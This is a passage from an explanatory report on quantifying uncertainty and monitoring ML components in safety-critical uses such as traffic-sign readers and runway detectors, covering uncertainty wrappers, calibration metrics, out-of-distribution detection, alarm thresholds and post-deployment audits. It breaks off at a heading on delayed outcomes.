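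Barber and colleagues also tried a weaker requirement, 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, without naming the groups in advance. A crude way to meet it is to require 99.5% coverage overall, because even if all the misses fell in a single group of 10%, they would affect only 5% of that group. They prove that no method can do essentially better, so the intervals must be very wide. Useful guarantees are possible if the groups are restricted, for instance to sets of similar patients. The developers of the sign reader therefore have to choose the groups that matter and accept having no guarantee for the others.

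### The uncertainty wrapper

The uncertainty wrapper, from the German software research institute Fraunhofer IESE, keeps the component's single answer and adds an upper bound on the chance that the answer is wrong. It produced the figures of 0.2% in dry weather and 1.7% in rain in Kläs and Jöckel's traffic-sign example. Kläs and Sembach (2019), in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, designed it to cover three sources of uncertainty: model fit, input quality, and use outside the intended scope.

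Engineers first list *quality factors* that could make the input harder to read, such as rain, darkness or dirt on the lens. They can measure these with other sensors as well as the camera. An algorithm then builds a decision tree, which uses questions ("more than 5 mm of rain an hour?", "dark?") to sort cases into groups called leaves, so that cases in the same leaf have a similar risk of error. The engineers then count the errors in each leaf on fresh calibration data and calculate an upper confidence bound on its error rate. If a leaf has 200 cases and no errors, the formula for an error-free test gives a bound of 3.4% at 99.9% confidence.

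A separate part of the wrapper estimates the probability that the component is outside its scope, for instance from the car's position. Let q be the bound from the leaf and s this second probability. If the engineers count every reading outside the scope as an error, the combined uncertainty is

u = s + (1 − s) × q

If q is 1.7% and s is 1%, u is about 2.7%. If the car is certainly abroad, s is 100%, and so is u. This is why the wrapper in Kläs and Jöckel's example could give only "below 100%" for New York.

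An expert can read the decision tree and object to a question that makes no sense, but the uncertainty estimates jump at the boundaries between leaves. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes a pedestrian detector whose estimated uncertainty was 16% at a distance of 11.450 and 43% at 11.451. The smoother trees tested in the study removed the jump but gave worse estimates overall.

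#### Traffic signs

In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023), Groß, Kläs and colleagues tested the wrapper on 1,307 series of photographs, each taken as a car approached a German traffic sign. They used 522 series for training, 392 for calibration and 392 for testing, with ten consecutive photographs from each. Software added rain, haze, dirt, blur and five other defects, in combinations drawn from German weather records and street locations.

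The network misclassified 7.89% of these pictures. When Groß and colleagues combined its predictions for each sign by voting, the error rate fell to 5.57% on average and to 3.69% by the tenth picture. They then added factors to the wrapper, such as how many earlier predictions matched the result of the vote. With these factors, the wrapper assigned its lowest uncertainty, 0.72% at 99.9% confidence, to 65.9% of cases. The original wrapper, which used each picture separately, assigned its lowest uncertainty to only about half as many cases, and that value was more than twice as high.

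There are reasons to be cautious about these impressive figures. The calibration data contained only 392 series, each repeated in 28 simulated settings. Even with no errors on 392 independent signs, the bound would be 1.7% at 99.9% confidence, so the 0.72% depends on counting many pictures of the same sign as separate evidence. Groß and colleagues also left out the scope estimate, because all their data lay within the scope. The 0.72% is still well above 1 in 1,000, although it covers all misreadings, not only dangerous ones.

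#### Blood cells

The medical study by Jöckel and colleagues illustrates the effect of dependent calibration data. A laboratory instrument measured tens of thousands of cells in a blood sample from each of 100 healthy donors, and small neural networks sorted the cells into types. The wrapper bounded the error for each cell at 99% confidence. The researchers used these bounds to calculate a range for the number of cells of each type. If a network assigns 1,000 cells to a type with an uncertainty of 2% each, and rejects 9,000 others with an uncertainty of 0.5% each, the range is 980 to 1,045.

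The ranges usually contained the true share and tended to be wider where the network was further off. Wide ranges had different causes. In one sample, the network was right and the manual sorting used as the reference was less accurate. In another, two populations of cells overlapped so much that only a new sample or different markers would have helped.

In sample 18, however, the network was wrong and the range was too narrow. Jöckel and colleagues suspect that the calibration data caused this, because its almost 2.3 million cells came from only 33 donors. Cells from the same person resemble each other, so they are not independent trials. Collecting enough independent cells would have required an unrealistic number of blood samples.

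#### Wrapper or conformal prediction

A comparison by Jöckel and colleagues at IESE found that the wrapper gave the most reliable uncertainty for single answers, a task for which conformal prediction was not designed. For sets of answers, combining the two methods worked best for adjusting the sets to the difficulty of each case and keeping coverage even across cases. The researchers helped to develop the wrapper, so an independent comparison would be useful. But the result fits how the methods work, because an engineer who needs a yes-or-no decision about one reading can use a bound on its error directly, while a set suits a car that can act on the lowest of several speed limits.

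### Language models

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, but the same answer can be worded in many ways, so these probabilities do not directly show whether the answer is right. Developers often instead ask the model how confident it is, or ask it the same question several times and see how often the answers agree.

Rabanser and colleagues collected self-ratings from agents and found the Claude models particularly well calibrated on both benchmarks. Calibration generally improved in newer models, but on GAIA their self-ratings did not separate successes from failures any better, and some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. Someone who gives a recent agent 100 research questions may therefore get a good forecast of how many answers will be right but little indication of which ones to check. The researchers suggest that developers have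 deliberately optimised calibration in training. If so, good calibration does not imply that an agent's self-ratings also distinguish its successes from its failures.

Confidence can be estimated without asking the model to assess itself, by running the same question several times and measuring how often the answers agree. If eight of ten runs give the same answer, the estimate is 80%. This works best for short answers, because a person or program has to decide whether longer ones mean the same thing. The method assumes that wrong answers vary more between runs than correct ones. A model that has learned a false fact may repeat it in every run, which would produce an estimate of 100% for a wrong answer.

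Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller, less accurate models were often as consistent as larger ones, so the same level of agreement can correspond to different success rates in different models. They did not test agreement as a measure of confidence. They attribute the variation that remains when randomness is set to its minimum to causes such as rounding differences and the load on the provider's servers. Agreement therefore depends partly on settings and hardware, and before relying on it, developers should measure how often the component succeeds on their own tasks when 80% of its runs agree. For an agent that sends emails or books flights, they also need a simulated environment in which it can repeat the task without real consequences.

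### Checking the estimates

#### Calibration error and the choice of bins

The usual check is to sort readings into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of readings in its bin. The result is the *expected calibration error*, and its value depends on how the bins are chosen.

Suppose the sign reader gave 100 readings a confidence of 85% and got all of them right, and gave another 100 a confidence of 95% and got 80 right. If all 200 readings go in a single bin, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 90%, so the calibration error is zero. With a separate bin for each confidence level, both gaps are 15 percentage points and the error is 0.15. The single bin hides how misleading the confidence is, since the readings with higher confidence were wrong more often.

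Very narrow bins cause the opposite problem. If every bin contains one reading at 90% confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 10 points when the reading is right and 90 points when it is wrong. A perfectly calibrated component would then have an average error of 18 points.

Angelopoulos and colleagues give an example in which the binned calibration error is far below the true error. The right answer is "yes" for the middle half of the inputs and "no" for the rest, so a model that always gives "yes" a 50% probability is perfectly calibrated. If its output instead rises slightly across the inputs, from 49.5% to 50.5%, each output belongs to just one input, whose answer is certain, and the true calibration error jumps to 0.5. The error measured with two bins is only 0.0025. With unlimited data, binning can hide error but not add it, so a low binned error is weak evidence of good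 calibration. They discuss an alternative, the *distance to calibration*, which is the smallest average change to the outputs that would make them perfectly calibrated. Here it is at most 0.0025, which seems a more sensible measure of such a small change in the outputs. Testers can bound this distance from data without assumptions about the distribution.

Anyone who reports a calibration error should at least give the bins and the number of cases in each, and repeat the calculation with different bins.

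#### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. At 90% confidence, a right prediction scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81. Lower scores are better, and calculating them doesn't require grouping predictions into bins.

The score is hard to interpret without a comparison. Giving every reading the correct average error rate e would score e × (1 − e), which is about 0.073 for the 7.89% error rate in the traffic-sign study. Separating risky readings from safe ones lowers the score, which is an improvement, while poor calibration raises it. The table gives the results of Groß and colleagues. Overconfidence is the part of the score that comes from estimates below the observed error rate.

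| Method | Brier score | Score with one average rate for all | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pictures, original wrapper | 0.0661 | 0.0726 | 0.000007 |
| Vote, original wrapper | 0.0498 | 0.0526 | 0.00004 |
| Vote, uncertainties multiplied | 0.0490 | 0.0526 | 0.0056 |
| Vote, lowest uncertainty in the series | 0.0481 | 0.0526 | 0.0002 |
| Vote, highest uncertainty in the series | 0.0588 | 0.0526 | 0.0000005 |
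| Vote, extended wrapper | 0.0356 | 0.0526 | 0 |

The original wrapper was only about 9% better than a single average rate, while the extended one was 32% better. Taking the highest uncertainty was safe but scored worse than the average rate. Multiplying the uncertainties treats the pictures as independent, so three readings that each have a 10% chance of error become one with a 0.1% chance. Because dirt on a sign spoils every picture of it, the multiplied estimates were highly overconfident. Their Brier score was still slightly better than the original wrapper's. Groß and colleagues conclude that the Brier score alone is not enough to judge uncertainty estimates.

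The medical scores are far better than those for traffic signs because the network made far fewer errors. The best wrapper scored 0.0043 on natural killer cells. Giving every prediction the same average error rate would have scored 0.0066, so the wrapper improved on that baseline by 35%, about the same as for traffic signs.

The score is almost useless for rare failures. If a component fails on 1 demand in 1,000, a confidence of 100% every time scores 0.001 and a confidence of 99.9% scores 0.000999. These scores are nearly identical, even though 100% confidence amounts to a claim that the component never fails.

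#### Ranking, and error against the share accepted

To decide which readings to accept, engineers mainly need the right ones to have higher confidence than the wrong ones. The usual measure is the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right reading has the higher confidence. If ties count as half, a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5. Ties matter for language models, which tend to state their confidence in round numbers. The formula that Rabanser and colleagues print counts a tie as a failure, so an agent that gave its confidence as 90 every time would score 0, not 0.5. A reader should check how two studies treat ties before comparing their scores.

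A *selective-prediction curve* shows more. The testers sort the readings by confidence and calculate the error rate among those they would accept at each threshold. The invented sign reader made 100 harmless errors on 5,000 signs, and its curve might look like this:

| Share of signs accepted | Signs | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5,000 | 100 | 2.0% |
| 90% | 4,500 | 27 | 0.6% |
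| 80% | 4,000 | 8 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2,500 | 5 | 0.2% |

Rejecting the least confident fifth of the signs removes 92 of the 100 errors. The remaining errors have such high confidence that rejecting more signs brings no further improvement unless the threshold excludes most of them. The misclassified pictures that remain are therefore worth examining closely. With a perfect ranking, the error rate would reach zero with 98% of the signs still accepted.

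Rejection also reduces the evidence about dangerous failures. If the car accepts 80% of signs, the test contains 4,000 accepted signs without a dangerous failure, and the 99% bound per accepted sign is 0.00115, which is above the target. The bound per sign the car passes, including rejected signs, is still 0.00092. The developers have to say which of these two rates the target refers to. They should also choose the threshold on different data from those they use to measure the error rate, or the error rate will look lower than it is.

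### When conditions change

All these checks describe only the data testers used. In the day-and-night example, suppose the cars are driven in a northern winter, when half the signs are seen in the dark. Coverage falls to 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 45%, or 70%, although neither the network nor the threshold has changed. Separate thresholds for day and night would have prevented this, because coverage would stay at 90% in each group whatever the mix.

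Separate thresholds no longer help if signs at night start to look different, for instance because the headlights of a new car model make them glare. The new sign images are not exchangeable with the old ones, and *Epistemic Deep Learning* warns that conformal methods may lose their coverage under such a shift unless developers extend them. Recalibrated scores and the wrapper's leaves have the same weakness, because both rely on error rates from the calibration data.

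How much the estimates deteriorate depends on the component and the change. Rabanser and colleagues tested several agents in 2026 and found that calibration and the ability to tell successes from failures both declined modestly on harder GAIA questions, though the decline varied considerably between models. This was a mild shift, since all the questions came from the same benchmark. A developer can run a similar test by calibrating the estimates on some conditions and checking them on others, such as a city or a make of camera deliberately left out of the calibration data. This shows roughly how quickly the estimates deteriorate, but only for changes the developer can think of.

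None of these methods can guarantee that its estimates hold in conditions missing from the calibration data. Suppose the sign reader's wrapper has factors for rain and darkness but none for snow, and the calibration signs include no snow. In daylight with no rain, the tree will put a sign half-covered by snow in the leaf for dry weather and daylight, and give the reading that leaf's low error bound. The scope estimate will not reflect the snow if it checks only the car's position. Adding 10,000 more calibration signs seen in dry weather and daylight would lower the leaf's bound further, and the wrapper would apply the lower bound to the snowy sign as well.

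## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and likely errors during operation

The uncertainty wrapper gave the snowy sign a low error bound because nothing in the car checked for snow. A *runtime monitor* tracks inputs, internal states or outputs during operation and signals when an output should not be trusted. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) divide these monitors into three kinds. One checks whether conditions lie within the operating domain, another whether the input resembles the training data, and the third whether the particular model being monitored is likely to be wrong. The researchers built one of each for a component that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft.

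### How each kind works

An operating-domain monitor applies written rules to sensor readings. The runway monitor compares six values with fixed ranges and rejects the picture if any value is out of range. For instance, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and must not roll more than 10° to either side. Engineers can verify these rules as they would ordinary software, but the rules cover only what the aircraft measures. The operating domain also required clear daylight and no fog, but the data included no weather readings to check.

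The training-data monitor learns its limits from pictures:

1. For every training picture, it calculates the brightness, the saturation, the amount of edges and the entropy, which here measures how varied the pixels are.
2. It fits a smooth curve to the values of each property.
3. It marks the most extreme values on each curve, such as the outer 1%, as out of bounds.
4. In flight, it calculates the same four properties and rejects a picture if any of them is out of bounds.

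The third monitor looks inside the network. It uses the numbers that the last layer before the output computes for each runway the network finds:

1. It records these numbers for the training pictures and keeps only those from correct detections.
2. It sorts them into groups of similar detections.
3. For each group, it stores the lowest and highest value of every number. These limits form a box.
4. In flight, it accepts a detection only if all its numbers fall inside one of the boxes.

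Low confidence, estimated by any of the methods in the previous section, can serve as the same kind of signal. Inconsistent outputs can too, such as when the component classifies a speed limit sign as 50, then 80, then 50 again as the car approaches.

The term "out of model scope" does not have a settled meaning. Dario and colleagues use it for inputs that the model gets wrong. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses it for inputs for which the model's internal representation lacks the features on which its predictions are known to rely. An input that the model gets right without those features is in scope by the first definition and out of scope by the second, so results for two "out-of-model-scope" monitors may not be comparable.

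### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues started with 12,212 synthetic training pictures from Google Earth Studio and kept the 64% that fell within the operating domain they had specified. They trained a small object detector on 6,410 pictures of 22 runways and used 1,458 pictures of five other runways for validation. The test set had 2,212 pictures of another 79 runways.

The detector's output for a picture counted as wrong if it failed to outline the runway closely, missed a runway, or reported one that wasn't there. It was wrong on 20.2% of the test pictures, which is far too many for a real landing but provided many errors for testing the monitors.

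The experiment used three metrics, each a share of the whole test set. *Safety gain* is the share of pictures that the detector got wrong and the monitor rejected. *Residual hazard* is the share that the detector got wrong and the monitor accepted. *Availability cost* is the share that the detector got right and the monitor rejected. The last column of the table is the error rate among the accepted pictures, calculated from the other three columns.

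| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Training data | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model errors | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Domain and training data | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Domain and model errors | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
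| Training data and model errors | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught almost half of the errors. Their combined gain was 9.7%, not far below the 12.7% total of their separate gains. Dario and colleagues conclude that the three kinds of monitor complement one another.

Comparing the monitors with random rejection makes that conclusion look weaker. The three monitors together rejected 40.8% of the pictures. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught 40.8% of the errors, for a safety gain of 8.2%. Three monitors that each rejected pictures at random would also have rejected mostly different pictures, so nearly additive gains are poor evidence that the monitors find different problems. Only the model-error monitor was clearly better than random rejection by itself, with almost twice the gain. Adding the training-data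 monitor to the other two caught more errors but did not make the accepted pictures more reliable.

This comparison slightly understates how well the operating-domain monitor performs. The monitor enforces the conditions under which the component is claimed to work, so it should reject an image taken outside them even if the detector is right.

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues altered the test pictures with brightness, fog, noise and two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. The aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so they tested only the other two monitors. The training-data monitor let no errors through in six of the 15 versions, but in each of those it rejected at least 99.8% of all pictures. In medium fog, it caught about three-quarters of the errors but unnecessarily rejected 58.7% of all pictures. Dario and colleagues find this acceptable because such conditions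 are rare. On medium frosted blur, it rejected 19% of the pictures but caught only about 16% of the errors, fewer than rejecting the same number at random would be expected to catch. This blur probably changes the four properties too little for the monitor to detect.

In the strongest noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of pictures, and the model-error monitor caught about 6% of those errors. Dario and colleagues suggest that whatever disturbs a model also disturbs a monitor that depends on the model's internal values. They therefore recommend filtering out clearly abnormal pictures first. They conclude that the monitors still reject too many good pictures for use in safety-critical systems.

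### An unfamiliar input is not the same as a wrong output

Monitors that flag inputs unlike the training data assume that a model works on familiar inputs and fails on unfamiliar ones. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) point out in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a model can also handle unfamiliar inputs correctly and get familiar ones wrong. The border between familiar and unfamiliar is also vague. When they brightened a set of small photographs in three steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%, and no step clearly marks the point where the pictures become unfamiliar. Testers can still tell whether a prediction is wrong by comparing it with the picture's label.

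Guérin and colleagues calculated how many errors a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would catch, using the known source of each picture in place of a real detector. They paired each of three familiar data sets with nine unfamiliar ones and tested two networks on every pair. When the unfamiliar pictures showed new kinds of object, every prediction about them was wrong by definition, yet the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of all errors in most of the tests. When the unfamiliar pictures were altered versions of familiar ones, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct predictions.

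These percentages depend on the share of unfamiliar inputs in the test data, which is usually much larger than the share in operation. Suppose a component is wrong on 1% of familiar inputs and on every unfamiliar one, and 1 input in 1,000 is unfamiliar. In 100,000 inputs, it would make 999 errors on familiar inputs and 100 on unfamiliar ones, so a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would catch only about 9% of the errors.

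The choice of target also changed which monitors looked best. The box method caught the most errors of the six monitors, but it did not stand out in the same way at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Developers who choose a monitor by its published score for unfamiliar inputs may therefore pick the wrong one. Dario and colleagues also left misclassified training pictures out when drawing the boxes, an easy change that raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77% on average and barely changed the share of rejections that were justified.

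An assessor still has reason to want unfamiliar inputs flagged even when the component reads them correctly, because the bound from the 5,000-sign test does not cover them.

### Detectors tuned on one kind of unfamiliar input

Many detectors reuse the monitored network's features or confidence. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this cannot work reliably, because a network learns only the features it needs to separate the classes it was trained on. They trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, a task that doesn't require telling dogs from cats. A detector that measured distances between the network's features scored 0.537 at telling dogs from the three known classes, where guessing would score 0.5.

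A classifier's confidence is an unreliable sign of whether an input is familiar, because it measures how sure the classifier is about which known label applies. Pictures from the training source often get low confidence when they show several objects, and unfamiliar pictures can get high confidence. Li and colleagues set the confidence threshold for 14 image classifiers so that 95% of familiar pictures passed, but on average more than 60% of unfamiliar pictures also passed.

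Tuning a detector on one kind of unfamiliar data helps it detect that kind but can make it worse at detecting others. When Li and colleagues restricted the distance method to the features that best separated familiar pictures from one unfamiliar set, its score rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But for one of their networks, the features that worked best against new kinds of object made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. Developers can't pick the right features without examples of the unfamiliar inputs the component will receive.

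An "anything else" class has the same limit. A network trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else", put bottles and cans in the extra class. It failed on hamsters and mice, which were closer to keyboards and porcupines.

Training a network to give low confidence to unusual pictures improved its detection of new classes on most benchmarks that included them, though not on handwritten digits. It also cut the network's accuracy on altered versions of familiar pictures by over 10%. A system that reads signs could therefore become better at detecting signs it was never meant to read but make more errors in rain.

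More data and larger models reduce the problem slowly. Even with the largest network Li and colleagues tested, which was trained on internet-scale data, any detector using the network's features would have an error of over 5%. Methods based on disagreement between possible models can even get worse as familiar data accumulate, because the models disagree less.

Li and colleagues set a demanding standard by counting every accepted input from another source as a failure. In one of their tests, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted over 95% of the examples from a second data set. That data set poses the same task, so the model may have answered many of the examples correctly. Their criticism matters most when the correct answer is not among the component's options. For example, a sign reader that can only report speed limits can't correctly read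 a 7.5-tonne weight limit, however high its confidence score.

### What theory rules out

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend their 2022 conference paper on whether any method could detect unfamiliar inputs in general. They call detection learnable if some method, given only familiar examples, approaches the lowest possible error as the number of examples grows, for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar sources under consideration. If all pairs are allowed, no method can do this, because the same input might come from either source.

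Assuming that the sources never overlap is not enough to make detection reliable. A picture that is not in the training set may belong to the familiar source but have been missed by the developers, or it may come from outside. The training data can be identical in both cases, so any method gives the same answer in both and is wrong in one.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that this obstacle remains even if developers can collect as many familiar examples as they like, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. But they list assumptions that make detection possible. If every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance τ from every familiar one, a monitor can accept only inputs within τ of a training example. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training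 examples fill the familiar region. If developers also know an upper limit on the size of that region, they can calculate in advance how many examples they need. Assuming that probability changes smoothly across inputs has a similar effect.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data often have such convenient properties. Fang and colleagues likewise find that detection can be learned when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in content and style. For road signs, assuming such properties is as doubtful as the smoothness assumption behind conditional coverage, because a few pixels of snow can matter more than the change from noon to dusk. Fang and colleagues conclude that one detector should not be expected to work everywhere. An assessor can therefore reasonably ask which unfamiliar inputs a monitor is meant to catch and what measurable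 property distinguishes them.

### Setting the threshold

Most monitors produce a score, and developers have to decide which scores lead to rejection. They usually score a set of labelled inputs and choose the threshold that does best on some measure of success. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested how the choice of these inputs affects the result, using 24 monitors and nine threats, including new kinds of object, blur and deliberate attacks. For each threat, they tuned the threshold separately on familiar pictures alone and on familiar pictures combined with examples of that threat, of the other eight, or of all nine.

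The thresholds worked best when developers tuned them on the very threat the monitor would face. Examples of other threats were a poor substitute. Without examples of the right threat, the best choice overall was to tune on familiar pictures alone and maximise the *g-mean*:

g-mean = √(share of errors caught × share of correct outputs accepted)

Monitors are supposed to guard against threats that nobody foresaw, but published results often come from monitors tuned on the same threat used in the test, so they will probably perform worse in the field. It is also common to set the threshold so that 95% of correct predictions pass. In the same experiments, this caught fewer errors than choosing the threshold that maximised the g-mean, and gave a worse balance overall.

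#### What 2,090 alarms mean

Suppose the invented sign reader makes 100 dangerous misreadings in 100,000 signs. A monitor catches 90% of them and raises a false alarm on 2% of the other 99,900 signs. That makes 90 real alarms and 1,998 false ones, so about 4% of the roughly 2,090 alarms are real. The monitor misses the other ten dangerous misreadings. Some of the false alarms will be for speed limits read too low, which are errors but not dangerous ones.

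The car would act on a dangerous misreading once in 10,000 signs instead of once in 1,000, provided that what it does after an alarm is safe. The loss of availability looks small, since the car can still use about 98% of the readings.

The burden is greater for the people who answer the alarms. At 40 signs an hour, 100,000 signs take 2,500 hours of driving, so a driver would get an alarm every 72 minutes but a real one only every 28 hours. Drivers who find nothing wrong 22 times for each real error may stop looking. If they ignore half of the real alarms, they correct only 45 of the 100 misreadings. Remote staff would have a similar problem, because a fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving one hour a day, would produce about 835 alarms daily. At two minutes each, checking them would take 28 hours of work a day to find 36 misreadings.

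Most alarms are false because dangerous misreadings are rare. Even if the monitor caught all 100 dangerous misreadings, fewer than 5% of its alarms would be real at the same false-alarm rate. To make half of the alarms real while still catching 90 of the misreadings, the developers would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.09%.

Moving the threshold trades missed errors against false alarms. The sign reader's monitor might offer these choices:

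| Threshold | Misreadings caught | False-alarm rate | Alarms | Real alarms | Misreadings missed | g-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few alarms | 60 | 0.2% | 260 | 23% | 40 | 0.77 |
| Middle | 90 | 2% | 2,088 | 4.3% | 10 | 0.94 |
| Many alarms | 97 | 10% | 10,087 | 1.0% | 3 | 0.93 |

The g-mean is highest at the middle threshold, but it doesn't account for how rare the errors are or how much harm they do. Moving from few alarms to the middle threshold prevents 30 more misreadings but adds about 1,800 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a missed misreading is at least 60 times as bad as a false alarm. Moving from the middle threshold to many alarms is worthwhile only if a missed misreading is more than about 1,140 times as bad. If drivers do ignore half of the frequent alarms but respond to the rare ones, the first threshold leads to 60 corrected misreadings and the middle one to only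 45.

The developers would also struggle to show that the monitor catches 90% of dangerous misreadings. They can estimate the false-alarm rate quite precisely from their 5,000-sign test, but the test contained no dangerous misreadings. For the developers to show a catch rate of at least 90% with 99% confidence, the monitor would have to catch 44 out of 44. At 1 misreading per 1,000 signs, they would need about 44,000 labelled signs to collect that many. They could produce misreadings faster by dirtying the lens or blurring the pictures, but the results of Dang and colleagues suggest that a monitor tuned and tested on dirt may do worse on snow.

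### Monitoring a window of inputs

A monitor can also compare a whole batch of recent inputs with the training data. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 1)* (2024) describes such a method, called SafeML:

1. Before release, engineers record how the values of a feature are distributed in the training data, as a curve that gives the share of values below each level.
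2. In operation, the monitor collects a batch of inputs and draws the same curve for them.
3. It measures the distance between the two curves. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest vertical gap between them, and the Wasserstein distance is the area between them.
4. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the system can disregard the component's output or adapt in some planned way.

Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* estimates a classifier's error rate from the distance between its inputs and its training data. The researchers took half of a German traffic-sign data set and added blur, fog or both. They formed 1,500 batches of 50 pictures and recorded each batch's distance and the share of signs the classifier got wrong. They fitted a curve to these pairs to estimate the error rate at any new distance.

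The estimated error rate was between 0% and 11% on ten batches of ordinary traffic signs, and between 88% and 100% on ten batches of house numbers from street photographs, which a traffic-sign classifier can't get right. For a person detector, the estimates were 1% to 15% on pictures from its own data set and 43% to 47% on street scenes from another. The method can therefore tell the sets apart, but Fraunhofer IESE gives no actual error rate for the street scenes, so the estimate of 43% to 47% is unchecked. Since blur and fog determined the curve for traffic signs, another change, such as a new camera that gives every picture a harmless tint, might produce a large distance with few errors.

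Some changes do not affect the inputs. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) distinguish *data drift*, in which the inputs change, from *concept drift*, in which the relation between inputs and answers changes. They note that developers often use input changes as a stand-in for performance because correct answers are rarely available in operation. If a country changed the meaning of an existing sign, the pictures would look the same and the distance would stay at zero, but the readings would be wrong.

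A window also takes time to fill. At one picture per sign and 40 signs an hour, a batch of 50 takes 75 minutes. A window that drops the oldest picture whenever a new one arrives can detect a change sooner, but the old pictures dilute the new ones. Suppose fog shifts a feature so that the gap between the curves is 0.5 when all 50 pictures are foggy. With 50 independent pictures, chance produces a gap above 0.23 about 1% of the time, so 0.23 is a reasonable threshold. The gap reaches that threshold when about 46% of the window is foggy, which takes 23 signs, or about 35 minutes of driving in fog.

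Detecting smaller changes requires larger windows. A change that opens a gap of only 0.15 would usually go undetected in a window of 50 pictures. A window of 200 pictures lowers the threshold to about 0.12 but spans five hours of driving. Taking ten pictures of every sign would fill a window of 50 after five signs, but pictures of the same sign are not independent, so chance gaps would be much larger. Even a well-chosen window cannot detect a single sign half-covered by snow, because one picture in 50 can change the gap by at most 0.02.

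## Tracking the error rate after deployment when correct answers are scarce

None of these monitors counts errors. Checking whether the sign reader still makes fewer than 1 dangerous failure in 1,000 signs requires comparing its readings with what the signs really showed, which nobody does in ordinary driving. Other components have the same problem. Firms that score loans or screen payments for fraud learn the right answer weeks to months after the decision, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026). Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) point out in *Suitability Filter* that nobody can ever observe how a patient would have fared under a different treatment.

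Practitioners count the lack of correct answers among the main barriers to monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as NIST AI 800-4, draws on three workshops with government agencies, companies and researchers in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. It sorts statements from both into gaps, barriers and open questions. People who check whether a system still works as intended were troubled more by how to measure than by what to measure. They lacked labelled data, agreed baselines, thresholds for taking action and reliable ways to detect a gradual decline. Practitioners across all kinds of monitoring also lacked trusted standards, qualified staff and access to information held by other firms.

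The report collects opinions and does not measure how common or serious each problem is. But its list is a fair description of what a monitoring plan needs, and the sign reader's developers can supply most of it.

### Four sources of evidence

| Source | When it arrives | What can mislead | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit with labels | Within days | Few failures in a small sample, and reviewers' mistakes | Estimating the error rate and triggering alarms |
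| Delayed outcomes | Weeks to months later | Cases whose outcome never becomes known | Checking the audits |
| Corrections by users | At once | Changes in users' habits | Deciding where to audit |
| Estimates from unlabelled data | At once | Changes in what the right answer is for a given input | Early warning |

#### Random audits

Suppose 1,000 cars together pass 40,000 signs a day, and reviewers label a random 200 of them. If the component fails dangerously on 1 sign in 1,000, the reviewers find a failure every five days on average. Because the sample is random, its failure rate is an unbiased estimate of the rate across all the signs the cars pass, even if the weather or the design of signs has changed.

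Random audits need many labels when failures are this rare, but reviewers can reduce the number by sampling more heavily where errors are likely. Suppose the cars record 100,000 signs, 100 of which the component dangerously misreads, and 80 of those misreadings are among the 10,000 readings with the lowest confidence. The reviewers label 3,000 signs from the low-confidence group and 3,000 from the rest, then weight the two error rates by the size of the groups. The resulting estimate is about as precise as one from 11,500 signs chosen at random from all 100,000. The reviewers still need to check the confident readings, because each failure they find in that sample of 3,000 represents about 30 in the whole group.

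*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli, 2026) combines such groups with unequal chances of selection inside each group. Under mild conditions, the combination has a smaller average squared error than either technique alone, even if the score used to pick cases is a noisy guide to errors. A badly misleading score can limit the gain.

#### Delayed outcomes

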